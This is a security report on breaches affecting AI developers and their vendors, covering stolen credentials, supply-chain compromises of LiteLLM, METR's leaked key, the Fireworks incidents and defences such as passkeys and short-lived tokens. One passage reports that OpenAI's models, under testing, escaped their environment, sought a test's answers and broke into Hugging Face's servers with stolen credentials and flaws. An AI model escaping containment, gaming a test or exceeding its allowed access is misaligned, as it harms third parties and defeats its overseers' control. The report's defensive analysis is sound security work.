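| March 2026 | Anthropic | A mistake in a software release | Source code of Claude Code | Outsiders noticed it |
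| April 2026 | Anthropic, through a vendor | A contractor's access, plus a location guessed with the help of files leaked from Mercor | Claude Mythos Preview | Press report |
| July 2026 | Hugging Face and OpenAI | OpenAI's own AI agents, using software flaws and stolen credentials | Production servers and stored secrets | OpenAI announced it |

Six of the 14 cases began with somebody misusing valid access or tricking a person who had it: Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Mixpanel and Mythos Preview. In five others, a mistake exposed the material, and no attacker is known to have used it. Two have no public explanation, and the last combined flaws and credentials. No case with a known cause and a human attacker clearly began with a software flaw, although Anthropic's August account of an April incident includes a flaw in a vendor's platform. This differs greatly from the general statistics,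 but with so few cases, two or three more could change the pattern considerably.

In about a third of the cases, an outside recipient, customer, contractor or supplier was part of the way in. These are the cases at Meta, Mistral and Mixpanel, and both Anthropic cases involving contractors. They include the two cases in which model weights leaked.

Criminals are also stealing other companies' access to AI models. In November 2026, WorkOS, Northflank and Trigger.dev, which provide services to software developers, disclosed hacks. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that hackers have been stealing AI access tokens to run models at somebody else's expense, a practice called "LLM-jacking".

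The table leaves out fraud at customer sign-up, in which someone lies to open a new account rather than taking over access that somebody already holds. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to the security vendor Aviatrix. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that in September US agencies accused six China-based firms of large-scale distillation from American models. Better protection of staff logins would not have stopped these customers. The defence is to check new customers and watch for bulk copying.

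### Leaks and flaws that need no stolen identity

Anthropic's document exposure in March 2026 is the clearest counterexample. The company published its blog with an off-the-shelf system that made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting. Close to 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Claude Mythos and details of a private retreat for chief executives, were therefore open to anyone who searched for them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* that Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge each located the material. Anthropic closed the access after Fortune, where Nolan works, alerted the company. It blamed "human error".

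Nobody had to sign in, so stronger logins would have made no difference. A system that keeps files private by default would have helped, and so would a routine search of the company's own public addresses. Days later, Anthropic made a similar mistake when a release of its coding tool, Claude Code, exposed around 500,000 lines of source code in roughly 1,900 files, according to Nolan (2026).

These leaks can still help an attacker who has a login. The draft announcement revealed the name Claude Mythos 12 days before launch, although there is no evidence that the Discord group used it.

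AI is a stronger reason to doubt that access will stay the main problem. Models can now find and exploit software flaws quickly. Help Net Security notes that Verizon's data ends before the surge in AI-assisted discovery, so flaws were already the most common way in before AI could have had much effect. Faster discovery also helps defenders, but only if they can install the fixes. In every year Verizon examined, 60% to 70% of the flaws on CISA's list were still open a week after detection. The median repair time is 43 days, which is far too slow if attackers can turn a newly announced flaw into a working attack within hours.

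Anthropic also gave Verizon data on 793 attackers it had acted against for misusing its models. Of the techniques they sought help with for getting into a system, 44% involved phishing and 32% involved exploiting flaws. Phishing has not become a more common way in despite this help, and Verizon suggests that better-written messages may not fool more people. Verizon is more worried about attackers exploiting flaws, which accounts for a rising share of breaches while they are getting AI help with it.

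An incident in July 2026 shows that capable models can combine stolen credentials with software flaws to break into another company's systems. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with some of their usual refusals reduced. According to ThreatDown, a security vendor that summarises OpenAI's account, the models used a previously unknown flaw in an internal tool to reach the open internet. They inferred that Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, probably held the answers to the test, and got into its production database with stolen credentials and further flaws. International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and reached hundreds of stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026) reports that OpenAI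 disclosed the incident on 21 July.

The developer would have needed both to protect its logins and to repair the software flaw that let the models out. When planning defenses, the order in which an attacker uses stolen credentials and software flaws matters less than whether either is enough to reach something valuable.

### What the public record misses

Companies decide much of what the public learns about their security failures. Breach-notification laws mostly concern personal data, so a company that loses research notes often has no duty to disclose it. The intrusion into OpenAI's forum didn't reach the news until more than a year after staff heard about it. Careless exposures are harder to keep quiet, because the outsiders who find them can publish. The table may therefore contain too many misconfigured databases and too few intrusions that only the victim noticed. Those missing intrusions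 could have begun with a stolen login or a software flaw, so it isn't clear whether including them would raise or lower the share that began with stolen or misused access.

Successful espionage is the largest gap in the data. Intruders in Mandiant's 2025 cases went unnoticed for a median of 14 days, but the median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers hired under false identities, according to Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026). These figures cover only intruders who were eventually found. Mandiant describes a China-linked espionage group that hid on network equipment unable to run detection software, then used valid credentials to reach its victims' servers. The group copied whole servers and read data from the copies, so it set off no alarms on the originals.

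The record on model weights needs the same caution. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), there were no confirmed, publicly documented cases of weight theft as of December 2025. None appears to have become public since, and Anthropic says nobody took weights in its April incident. The Meta and Mistral leaks don't contradict this if theft means breaking into a developer to take weights it was keeping to itself, because Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers and Mistral had given its model to early customers. Both leaks show how easily weights spread once an outsider has a copy.

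The lack of confirmed thefts is some evidence that model weights are hard to steal, or that few attackers have seriously tried. It would be stronger evidence for customer data, because stolen customer data tends to reappear in extortion demands or on criminal markets. A state could run stolen weights in secret, so the developer's best chance of discovering the theft is while the files are leaving its network.

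## Protecting staff logins, API keys and agents' credentials

Stolen credentials cause enough breaches to justify systematic work on them, whatever their exact share. A developer should first list every identity it has, then make sign-in harder to fake, shorten the life of its credentials, and narrow what each one can do. The order isn't strict. For example, a team that finds a working key in public code should revoke it the same day. But listing identities first helps because a company that starts with sign-in tends to protect only the accounts it remembers, and an attacker can get in through a single forgotten one.

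### Listing every identity

Comet sells Opik, a platform for testing and monitoring AI applications. *Your AI Evaluator Holds Keys Worth Stealing* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an intruder used an idle account there to take 29 keys. Comet found out when an AI provider noticed unusual activity and told the company. Because the account was idle, Comet could have closed it earlier with very little disruption.

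The list should cover people and machine identities, which usually far outnumber people. *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths* (Van Tuyl, 2026) recommends finding out what created each machine identity, what it connects to and what it can access. Recording a named owner, the date of last use and an expiry date also helps. No single system holds all of this, so the security team has to combine the staff directory with the account lists of its cloud providers, code host and AI suppliers, then search its own code and file storage for credentials missing from all of them.

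An account can often reach more than its permissions suggest. The security company Sysdig investigated an attack that began with test credentials in publicly readable cloud storage. The intruder used them to alter a small cloud program that had greater permissions than the test account, and gained full administrator rights within eight minutes. The attack spread across 19 identities, and the intruder ran AI models at the victim's expense. A reviewer who looked only at the test account might have rated it harmless, so reviewers also need to check which programs an account can change and what those programs can do.

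Failing to replace even one leaked credential can leave an attacker with access. Grafana Labs' *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) describes how malicious code leaked credentials from the software company's build machines on 11 May 2026. Staff replaced the credentials they believed the code had exposed, but missed one. Three days later, an attacker used it to start copying the company's entire collection of code, then demanded a ransom, which Grafana Labs refused to pay.

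Deleting an unused account can break things that nobody knew depended on it. A cautious team first disables the account for a few weeks, then deletes it if nobody complains.

### Why a fake site can relay a code but not a passkey

Many companies protect logins with a password and a six-digit code from an app on the employee's phone. The code stops someone who has only the password. It doesn't stop a fake site that acts as a relay:

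1. The employee follows a link to a page that looks like the company's sign-in page but has a slightly different address.
2. She types her password, and the fake site immediately enters it on the genuine site.
3. The genuine site asks for a code, so the fake site asks her for one.
4. She types the code, and the fake site passes it on before it expires, typically within 30 seconds.
5. The genuine site accepts the login and issues a session token to the attacker.

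The real site can't detect this from the code, because the code is the same wherever she types it. Codes sent by text message have the same weakness, and so do phone prompts that ask her to approve a login, since she believes she has just started one.

A passkey uses a pair of mathematically linked keys instead. When the employee registers with the genuine site, her device creates a private key, which it keeps, and a public key, which it gives to the site. The site can use the public key to check a signature made with the private key, but not to make one. The device also records the site address that the pair belongs to. A hardware key works in the same way but keeps the private key in a small separate device. Signing in then takes four steps:

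1. The genuine site sends a random number that it has never used before.
2. The browser adds the address of the page it is actually showing.
3. The device looks for a passkey registered to that address, asks the employee for a touch, fingerprint or PIN, and signs the number and the address together.
4. The site checks the signature, the number and the address.

If the employee is on the fake site, the browser gives her device the fake site's address. The device has no passkey for that address, so it signs nothing. Even if a faulty device did sign, the signature would cover the wrong address and the genuine site would reject it. The attacker can't correct the address without invalidating the signature, and can't reuse an old signature because the random number changes each time. Passkeys are more reliable than training people to spot fake addresses because they protect the employee even if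 she doesn't notice the fake one.

Passkeys don't protect against a fake login site if the genuine site still accepts a code as an alternative. The fake site can show an error for the passkey and ask for the code instead. A company therefore has to switch off the weaker methods as well as introduce passkeys. Switching them off is usually harder, because some older software supports only passwords and codes.

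Some passkeys stay on one device, while others sync through an Apple, Google or password-manager account. Syncing makes a lost phone less of a problem, but someone who takes over the syncing account may get the passkeys too. Staff who can reach model weights or administer other people's accounts should use hardware keys, which cost a few tens of dollars each. Each person needs two so that losing one doesn't lock them out.

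### What passkeys leave open

A passkey protects sign-in, but malicious software can still copy the session token that the site then stores in the browser. Van Tuyl points out that intruders have collected these tokens for years because the sessions have already passed the second-factor check. He is sceptical of browsers with a built-in AI agent for the same reason, since they add more automation to software that already holds many credentials.

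The simplest control is to shorten sessions, but people then have to sign in more often. Anthropic requires hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. That would be too disruptive for email, where once a day is more reasonable. Sites can also require the passkey again before a dangerous action, such as creating an API key or changing someone's permissions, which interrupts people only occasionally. Some browsers can tie a session to a private key in the laptop's security chip and regularly prove to the site that they still have access to the key. A copied token then soon stops working on another computer. Users notice nothing, but the site, the browser and the laptop must all support the method.

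An attacker who controls the employee's laptop doesn't need to copy the token, because they can work through her open session. A hardware key limits them somewhat, because it signs only when touched, but they can wait for her to touch it. The main defence is to keep laptops clean by admitting only devices the company manages and keeps up to date, and by restricting what software people install. The software restrictions are a burden for AI researchers, who constantly try unfamiliar packages. Administrators can do their most sensitive work on a second laptop with no email or general browsing. Few people will put up with carrying two laptops, so it makes sense to require this only of people whose accounts could be used to do the most damage.

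The help desk is the remaining gap, because its staff can issue a replacement passkey to anyone who convincingly claims to have lost theirs. In Mandiant's cloud cases, attackers most often got in by deceiving someone in real time. Knowing an employee's manager and current project doesn't prove a caller's identity, and neither does a familiar voice, since software can clone it. Staff should end the call and ring back on a number already on file, then get the employee's manager to confirm the request through a separate channel. For privileged accounts, the employee should appear in person or wait a day while the system notifies their other devices.

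Under these rules, a locked-out employee will sometimes lose a morning's work, or more if they are travelling. A spare hardware key prevents most of these delays. Help-desk staff also need management's support when they refuse an impatient executive, because attackers often impersonate executives.

### Keys and tokens for programs

Programs can't touch a hardware key, so most prove their identity with a stored secret. Thieves can turn such secrets into money quickly. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) reports that LLM-jacking, the use of stolen credentials to run models on a victim's account, has led to fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Muncaster (2026) gives a higher total in his title, *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*. Both articles cover Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), which also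 describes underground markets for these credentials.

A conventional API key works for anyone who has a copy, often for years. The alternative is a short-lived token that a machine requests when it needs one. Suppose a program on a rented server has to read a dataset. The cloud platform signs a statement identifying the server and the job it is running. The program sends the statement to the data service, which checks the signature, looks up what that job may do, and returns a token that works for perhaps an hour. The programmer never handles a secret, so they can't paste one into a shared file.

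| | Long-lived API key | Short-lived token for a verified machine |
|---|---|---|
| What the program stores | The key itself | No lasting secret |
| How long a stolen copy works | Until someone revokes it | Minutes or hours |
| After a leak into public code | Anyone can use it | It has probably expired |
| If an intruder controls the machine | The intruder can take the key and leave | The intruder can request new tokens until they lose control |
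| Cost | Little at first, then regular replacement | More setup, and both services must support it |

Making tokens short-lived doesn't help while an intruder is still on the machine. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a scenario in which an attacker exploits a flaw in a web application to obtain its server's temporary credentials, then uses them to run AI models in several regions. Once the developer repairs the flaw, though, the attacker loses access when the last token expires.

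Where a service accepts only long-lived keys, developers can limit the damage in other ways. First, each key should work for only one project, and only on the models and actions that project needs. Cloud customers can also cap the permissions of whole groups of accounts. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* recommends organisation-wide permission policies, which can, for instance, block AI models in every account that doesn't need them.

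A network restriction makes the service reject a key unless the request comes from the company's own IP addresses, so a thief who finds the key in public code can't use it from elsewhere. This works well for servers, whose addresses rarely change. Staff who travel have to connect through the company's network first, which slows them down.

A spending cap limits the loss from a stolen API key when other defenses fail, provided that it stops the key and doesn't just send an email. If each project has its own key, normal use is fairly predictable, so the cap can be tight. The drawback is that a busy but legitimate job may stop overnight. But when a thief uses up the allowance, the project's own work stops too, which will prompt someone to investigate.

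Rotation means replacing a credential with a new one and revoking the old. People sometimes forget to revoke the old one, which then keeps working. Replacing keys every 90 days limits how long an unnoticed leak stays useful, but it is tedious by hand and can break programs that still use the old key. After its May incident, Grafana Labs introduced a broker, a service that issues short-lived credentials with limited permissions on request. Each code repository had to switch to the broker before normal work there could resume.

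### METR's stolen key

METR is a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. METR (2026) published an unusually detailed account of how it lost an API key in March 2026. One of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal server rented from Amazon. The researcher had deliberately made the server reachable from the internet, but required a Google login. An AI had written most of the app that controlled the agents, and a flaw in it silently turned off the login check. For several days, anyone who found the address could use the app.

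METR suspects that the attacker found the server by searching records of newly registered sites, such as certificate logs, for words associated with AI agents. The attacker asked one of the agents for its API key and got it. They also added their own login credential to the server so they could return. Over the next three weeks, they used the key to run publicly available models, consuming credits that would have cost about $600,000. METR lost no money because the model's developer had given it the credits for free.

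That is nearly $30,000 of use a day, and METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed:

- Its evaluations use large volumes of model output and routinely produce odd errors, including refusals for sending too many requests, so staff had learned to ignore these.
- Its usage dashboard did not show those refused requests to all users.
- It wasn't paying for the credits, so no bill or budget drew attention to them, and keys of this kind had no option for a spending limit.

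Once staff realised the increase didn't come from an evaluation, they traced it to the server. They revoked all of the researcher's access, preserved a copy of the server as evidence, replaced every credential on it, wiped the researcher's laptop and alerted the AI company. METR and an outside security firm, Calif, found no compromise beyond the one key.

METR then clarified its rules about putting its credentials on other people's equipment, and introduced a security review for any app a researcher wants to make public. It widened its monitoring, reduced the number of meaningless alerts and added spending alerts to keys where it could. It has since made its credentials expire sooner and narrowed their permissions, partly in response to a separate campaign against it in May.

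The review most directly addresses the original fault. A security check "fails open" if it lets people in when it breaks and "fails closed" if it keeps everyone out. A reviewer can test for this in a few minutes by breaking the login check on purpose and trying to get in. Having an AI write an app quickly is fine for an experiment on a laptop, but somebody has to run this test before the app goes online with a live key inside.

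Spending alerts would have shortened the incident but not prevented it. A hard cap of, say, $2,000 a day would have done more, because it would have limited three weeks of theft to $42,000 of credits. METR had no way to set a cap, so AI companies that give evaluators free access should offer caps on free keys too.

The damage stayed small mainly because METR had separated its keys by sensitivity. This researcher had no access to unreleased models or to models without safeguards. The same careless setup with a more powerful key could have exposed a model like Claude Mythos Preview.

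The agent also didn't need access to its own key. As with the data-labelling platform, a separate program can hold the key, so nobody can get the agent to reveal it. Many organisations run such a program, called a gateway, for all their AI traffic. A gateway reduces the number of places a key can leak from, but it also stores all the keys together.

### How LiteLLM became a collector of credentials

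LiteLLM is a popular open-source gateway that gives programs a single way to call models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that in a scan of roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet, nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key. Attackers also compromised the LiteLLM software itself twice in 2026, which let them reach companies that had configured it correctly.

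Programmers usually install LiteLLM from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public library of Python software. In March the attackers obtained a token for publishing there and uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) traces the token leak to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used in its build process and that attackers had already compromised. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malicious versions searched each computer they ran on for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a server whose name resembled LiteLLM's.

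LiteLLM says the packages were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's figure is more plausible because it counted over 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions alone, and LiteLLM's normal rate of around 1,700 installs a minute would produce only about 68,000 in 40 minutes. The number of victims is much smaller than the number of downloads because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that the releases may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organisations.

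Investigators linked the March attack to a group called TeamPCP, which used stolen credentials to steal more. According to the journalist Andy Greenberg, quoted in *Two Alleged ‘TeamPCP’ Hackers Arrested in Australia* (Krebs, 2026), the group hides code in a tool that programmers use, and the code steals credentials from their machines. Some of those programmers write tools of their own, so the group can use their credentials to publish malicious versions of those too. *Shai-Hulud hackers* (Cluley, 2026) names OpenAI among the thousands of victims of the group's wider campaign. Australian police charged two men in August.

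The second compromise, in October, began with a key that LiteLLM's developers knew had leaked. Nobody has publicly identified the attacker. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026) reports that on 27 May someone published a file containing the master key to an internal platform for running AI agents. The team quickly removed the file and marked the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On 10 October, 136 days after the leak, the attacker used the key to enter the platform. A rule that every key expires after 90 days would have disabled it in August.

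The platform held a GitHub token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation. The agents needed it only to propose code changes, but it gave full control of every repository. GitHub had issued it after the owner passed the two-factor check, so it was exempt from the repeat checks GitHub normally makes before sensitive actions. A hardware key on the owner's account would therefore have made no difference. The attacker used the token to extract two engineers' tokens from the automated build system.

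LiteLLM normally required each release to be approved from a special account locked to a physical device in its office. That week the team had relaxed the rule to speed up bug fixes, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. On 21 October the attacker used one stolen token to start a release and another to approve it. Two-party approval offers little protection if a thief can get both parties' credentials. At least one approval should require something a thief can't copy, as LiteLLM's usual rule did. Wang notes that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove even that rule, though this would have been more noticeable, so it is just as important to keep owner-level tokens out of everyday systems.

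PyPI said in its April report that LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishers after the March attack. This PyPI scheme replaces permanent publishing tokens with short-lived ones issued to a verified build system. It protects against a thief who has copied a token, as happened in March. But in October the malicious release came from LiteLLM's own pipeline, which the attacker controlled.

The malicious version of LiteLLM was on PyPI for under two hours and had about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. It ran whenever Python started, even for programs unrelated to LiteLLM. It collected browser data and the login files of AI coding tools, among other things, according to The Hacker News' *LiteLLM Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Delivering Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (2026). Cornelißen (2026), in *LiteLLM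 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer*, explains that on cloud servers it also requested the machine's own temporary credentials. About four and a half hours after the upload, the attacker was checking which AI models they could run with stolen Amazon credentials.

One way companies that use such packages can protect themselves is with a cooldown, a setting PyPI recommends that makes the installer ignore any version less than, say, three days old. This would have been enough both times, because PyPI quarantined every malicious LiteLLM version within three hours. A cooldown also delays urgent fixes, so security updates need an exception. Somebody still has to examine new releases during the wait, which security researchers do for PyPI with automated scans.

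A lock file lists the exact version of each package and a checksum of its contents, so the installer rejects anything else. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no such file and took the newest version. LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-to-run copy of the software) was unaffected by the March attack because its package versions were fixed in advance. In October the attacker replaced the images too, including those labelled "latest" and "stable". A company therefore needs to specify an image by its checksum, which changes with the contents, rather than by a label, which the publisher can move to a different image.

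Build machines and test environments should hold no production credentials, because malicious code running there could steal them. If a server can contact only approved addresses, the code can't easily send secrets to an unknown one. After an infection, the company has to use a clean computer to replace every credential that the infected machine could reach.

These precautions matter even to AI developers who don't use LiteLLM, because anyone who trains models relies on hundreds of open-source packages, and any of them could carry the same code.

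### Identities for AI agents

LiteLLM's agent platform used a person's credentials because they were at hand, as many experiments with agents do. If the agents had had their own identity, which could only propose changes to chosen repositories, the attacker who broke in would have gained little more than the ability to propose changes. When an agent uses a person's credentials, the logs also record its actions under that person's name, and nobody can cut off the agent without locking out the person.

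Each agent should therefore have its own identity, with a named human owner and an entry in the inventory. When it works for someone, its token should identify both the agent and that person, and should allow only what both are permitted to do. That way, an assistant with wide access to the company's code can't show a user a project she isn't allowed to see. If an agent starts other agents, each should get its own identity, with the same expiry time as the first agent's and no more rights than the first agent had. Agents sometimes use their access in ways nobody intended, so the systems they connect to have to enforce these limits, whatever the agents' instructions.

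*Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, explains that existing sign-in standards assume predictable software and a single identity behind each request. This makes them hard to apply to agents, because an agent chooses its own steps, and several agents and a person may share responsibility for one action. The brief suggests granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them straight afterwards, although it presents this as an open research question. Some developers already let users grant one-time access to sensitive information, or run an agent in a "logged out" mode with no access to the user's credentials.

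It also describes a limit on what an agent should be able to do at once. An agent that can read private data, receive material from untrusted sources and send messages externally could leak that data to an attacker. Removing any one of these three abilities greatly reduces the risk. For example, an email assistant could read the whole inbox but send messages only to approved recipients.

Expiring permissions are a nuisance for recurring jobs, such as an agent that updates someone's calendar every morning. A user who has to approve the same request every day will soon do so without reading it. It is better to approve the schedule once, with access to only that calendar, and have the system issue a new short-lived token for each run. The approval should still expire after a few months, so that an agent people have stopped using doesn't keep its access indefinitely.

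## Giving vendors, contractors and evaluators access

A developer can decide how its own staff sign in and watch what they do afterwards, but it has much less control over a vendor's staff. Although the developer grants them access, the vendor hires them, runs their computers and sees the first signs of trouble. The vendor may take days to pass on a warning because it doesn't yet know how bad the problem is or doesn't want to lose the contract.

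A vendor may hold copies of the developer's data, credentials for the developer's systems, or both. The cases below show that copies and credentials need different defences.

### When the supplier already has the data

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to see how people used the website where programmers manage their OpenAI accounts. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), Mixpanel discovered on 9 November 2025 that an attacker had got into its systems and exported a dataset. It gave OpenAI a copy 16 days later. The data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, mostly of API customers, but no passwords, keys or chats.

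The attacker never had to enter OpenAI's systems, so stronger login security there wouldn't have helped. OpenAI could only have reduced the harm by sending Mixpanel less data. An analytics company has to tell users apart to count how many click on a button, but it doesn't need to know who they are. The developer can give each user a random identifier and keep the list that matches identifiers to names. A thief would then get very little that helps with phishing, which OpenAI warned its customers to expect. However, the developer's own staff can't look up a customer by name in the analytics tool.

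OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and said it would raise its security requirements for all vendors, but dropping a vendor protects only future data. A developer that also keeps a record of which fields go to which supplier can work out who is affected without waiting two weeks for the stolen file.

The breach at Mercor exposed the naming format that helped the Discord group find Claude Mythos Preview. Mercor works with several leading developers, so one intrusion there can expose material from competing companies. Each developer sees only its own contract and can't easily tell how well Mercor keeps its clients' material separate.

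A developer can ask a supplier that works for several developers to use separate storage and credentials for each client, so that a login for one client's files doesn't open another's. Suppliers may resist because shared systems are cheaper to run. Even with separate storage, someone who rates answers for two developers knows things about both, so a developer should tell these workers only what they need for the task.

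### Fireworks AI: valid credentials and silent alerts

Fireworks AI runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, for more than 10,000 customers. On 6 October 2026 it found that somebody was misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) summarises the company's two bulletins. In the first, Fireworks said the attacker had accessed API keys and tokens that some customers had stored for evaluation jobs, but that it had no evidence of access to their datasets or models. On 9 November it said the attacker had also accessed billing information and, for a few customers, datasets and incomplete model weights. Although the weights were incomplete, this comes closer to a confirmed theft of weights than the leaks at Meta and Mistral. Fireworks has not said how the attacker first got its credentials.

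Some of the damage came from a second intrusion. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 23 October criminals attacked a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and used it to reach those machines the next day. Fireworks' customers depended on the security of a company they had no contract with and may never have heard of.

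Three customers (Uber, Cursor and Notion) have traced losses to Fireworks. David notes that no public statement confirms that one intrusion caused all the losses, but each customer had given Fireworks a different kind of access.

Attackers stole the names, addresses, dates of birth and driving licence numbers of 149,346 people from Uber. Uber had set up alerts for unauthorised access, but none went off because the attackers used the credentials of its vendor Fireworks, according to Slashdot's *Uber Says Hackers Stole Info On Nearly 150K Driver's Licenses* (2026). CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver’s License Records* (2026) adds that Uber had created the storage that held the data so that Fireworks could do its work, and that the credentials opened no other Uber systems. So Uber had limited which systems Fireworks could reach, but it couldn't distinguish the attackers from Fireworks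 within that storage.

Uber needed alerts for unusual use, such as a vendor's account opening far more records in an hour than its normal work requires. It could probably also have stored fewer licence images. The stolen data included both the images and information extracted from them, which suggests that Fireworks' models extracted that information. If so, Uber could have deleted each image soon after a model had processed it, and an intruder would have found perhaps a week's worth of images.

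According to David, the attacker read Uber's data on 7 October, the day after Fireworks found the misuse. Claims Journal's *Uber Says US Drivers' License Data Stolen in Data Breach* (2026) reports that Fireworks told Uber on 9 October and that Uber then cut its data connections. Fireworks may not have known by 6 October that Uber was at risk, but if it had called that day, Uber could have disconnected as a precaution, which might have protected the data.

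It is also unclear who was supposed to monitor the storage. A former driver sued Fireworks on 17 November in a proposed class action. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) reports that the driver alleges Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to the storage. No court has tested that claim yet. When one company builds a system and another holds the credentials, each can easily assume the other is checking the logs, so the contract should assign that job to one of them.

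Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that Fireworks could read but not change. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains how much damage followed from that limited access:

1. The attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, which Cursor had shared for training models.
2. A few of the records contained credentials that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of the online services that Cursor's staff use.
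3. In those services the attacker found archived source code, customer support emails and more credentials.
4. On 29 October the attacker used one of the stolen credentials to put malicious copies of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's extension store. They stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received one.

Anthropic had no part in this, but the attacker used its product's name to reach programmers who trusted it. Read-only access stops a vendor from damaging the files, but it doesn't protect other systems if the files contain credentials for them. Before sharing data, a developer should scan it for secrets and revoke any that still work. Cursor has since added more scanning of this kind. Scanners are good at spotting API keys, which have recognisable formats, but they often miss ordinary passwords typed into a conversation.

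Notion, which makes workplace software, used Fireworks to sort customers' AI chats into categories. Fireworks had promised in its contract not to keep the data, but Notion learned during its investigation that Fireworks had kept some, as KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) reports. The chats were not labeled with who wrote them, and under 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected. *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that Notion later also found exposed API keys for other companies' services.

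Fireworks says its main services keep no data by default (杨, 2026, *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*). A customer can't see from outside whether such a setting is on for every service it uses. It can ask for the right to inspect the vendor's storage, or send a few made-up records and later have the vendor search for them in front of an auditor. Neither check is foolproof, because the vendor can overlook a copy. Notion's best protection turned out to be that the chats it sent had no names attached, which was something it controlled.

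### Why stolen Drift tokens failed against Okta

In August 2025, attackers used OAuth tokens stolen from Drift, Salesloft's sales tool, against more than 700 organisations. Okta, which sells sign-in software, was also a Drift customer. The attackers tried a stolen token on Okta's Salesforce account, but Salesforce refused it. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) attributes the refusal mainly to a setting Okta had chosen, which limited connections to approved network addresses.

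Before the attack, Drift had given customers access to the range of IP addresses its servers used, so Okta could approve only those addresses. The attackers had the token but were connecting from outside that range.

Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025) describes a similar attack that autumn through Gainsight, another supplier that held tokens for its customers' Salesforce accounts. Okta also used Gainsight and says it again lost nothing. The setting that protected Okta is part of Salesforce and available to any customer, so Okta's interest in selling its own products is little reason to discount the advice.

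To use the restriction without locking out its own staff, Okta had to send all of its employees' traffic through a company network with fixed addresses. Many online services don't offer the setting. The restriction also doesn't stop an attacker who connects from the vendor's real servers. Nobody has said publicly where the attackers in the Uber case connected from, so it isn't clear whether the restriction would have helped there. Cursor has since extended its network restrictions so that a stolen credential won't work outside its intended location.

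Okta also recommends tying each token to the program that requested it. The program signs every request with a private key, much as a passkey does at sign-in, so a copied token is useless without that key. This works even when the vendor's IP addresses change often.

Both measures therefore stop a thief who copies a credential and leaves, which is what happened to Drift's customers. An intruder who remains in the vendor's systems is limited only by what the token permits. A sales chat tool may need to create new contacts in Salesforce, but it rarely needs to download all of a company's support conversations.

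### Screening people whom somebody else hires

Network rules do little to stop a vendor's worker who signs in properly and then misuses the access. The developer depends on the vendor to hire carefully, and Anthropic found in 2026 that many of its vendors had not done so.

Roughly 50,000 people used Anthropic's human feedback platforms in the eleven months to April 2026, and only the vendors had vetted them. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that many vendors had no screening that could stop even "CB-1 threat actors", apparently the less capable of the people who Anthropic fears might seek chemical or biological weapons. It also concluded that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, such as a role in red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave.

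Anthropic then looked for signs that anyone had done this. It used a model to review everything people had typed on the platforms in that period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of those. Of the other 440, all but 62 came from red-teaming Anthropic had asked for. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had harmful or innocent uses.

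That is good evidence that the weak screening did little harm of this particular kind. It is much weaker evidence about distillation, because someone copying a model's answers to train a rival would ask ordinary questions. The 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges, or 2,660 each on average, so four typical workers would have seen over 10,000 exchanges in their normal jobs. Anthropic's threshold is roughly 10,000 transcripts, and a transcript can contain several exchanges, so reaching it might take 20 or 30 workers. The only unusual thing they would have to do is save the text.

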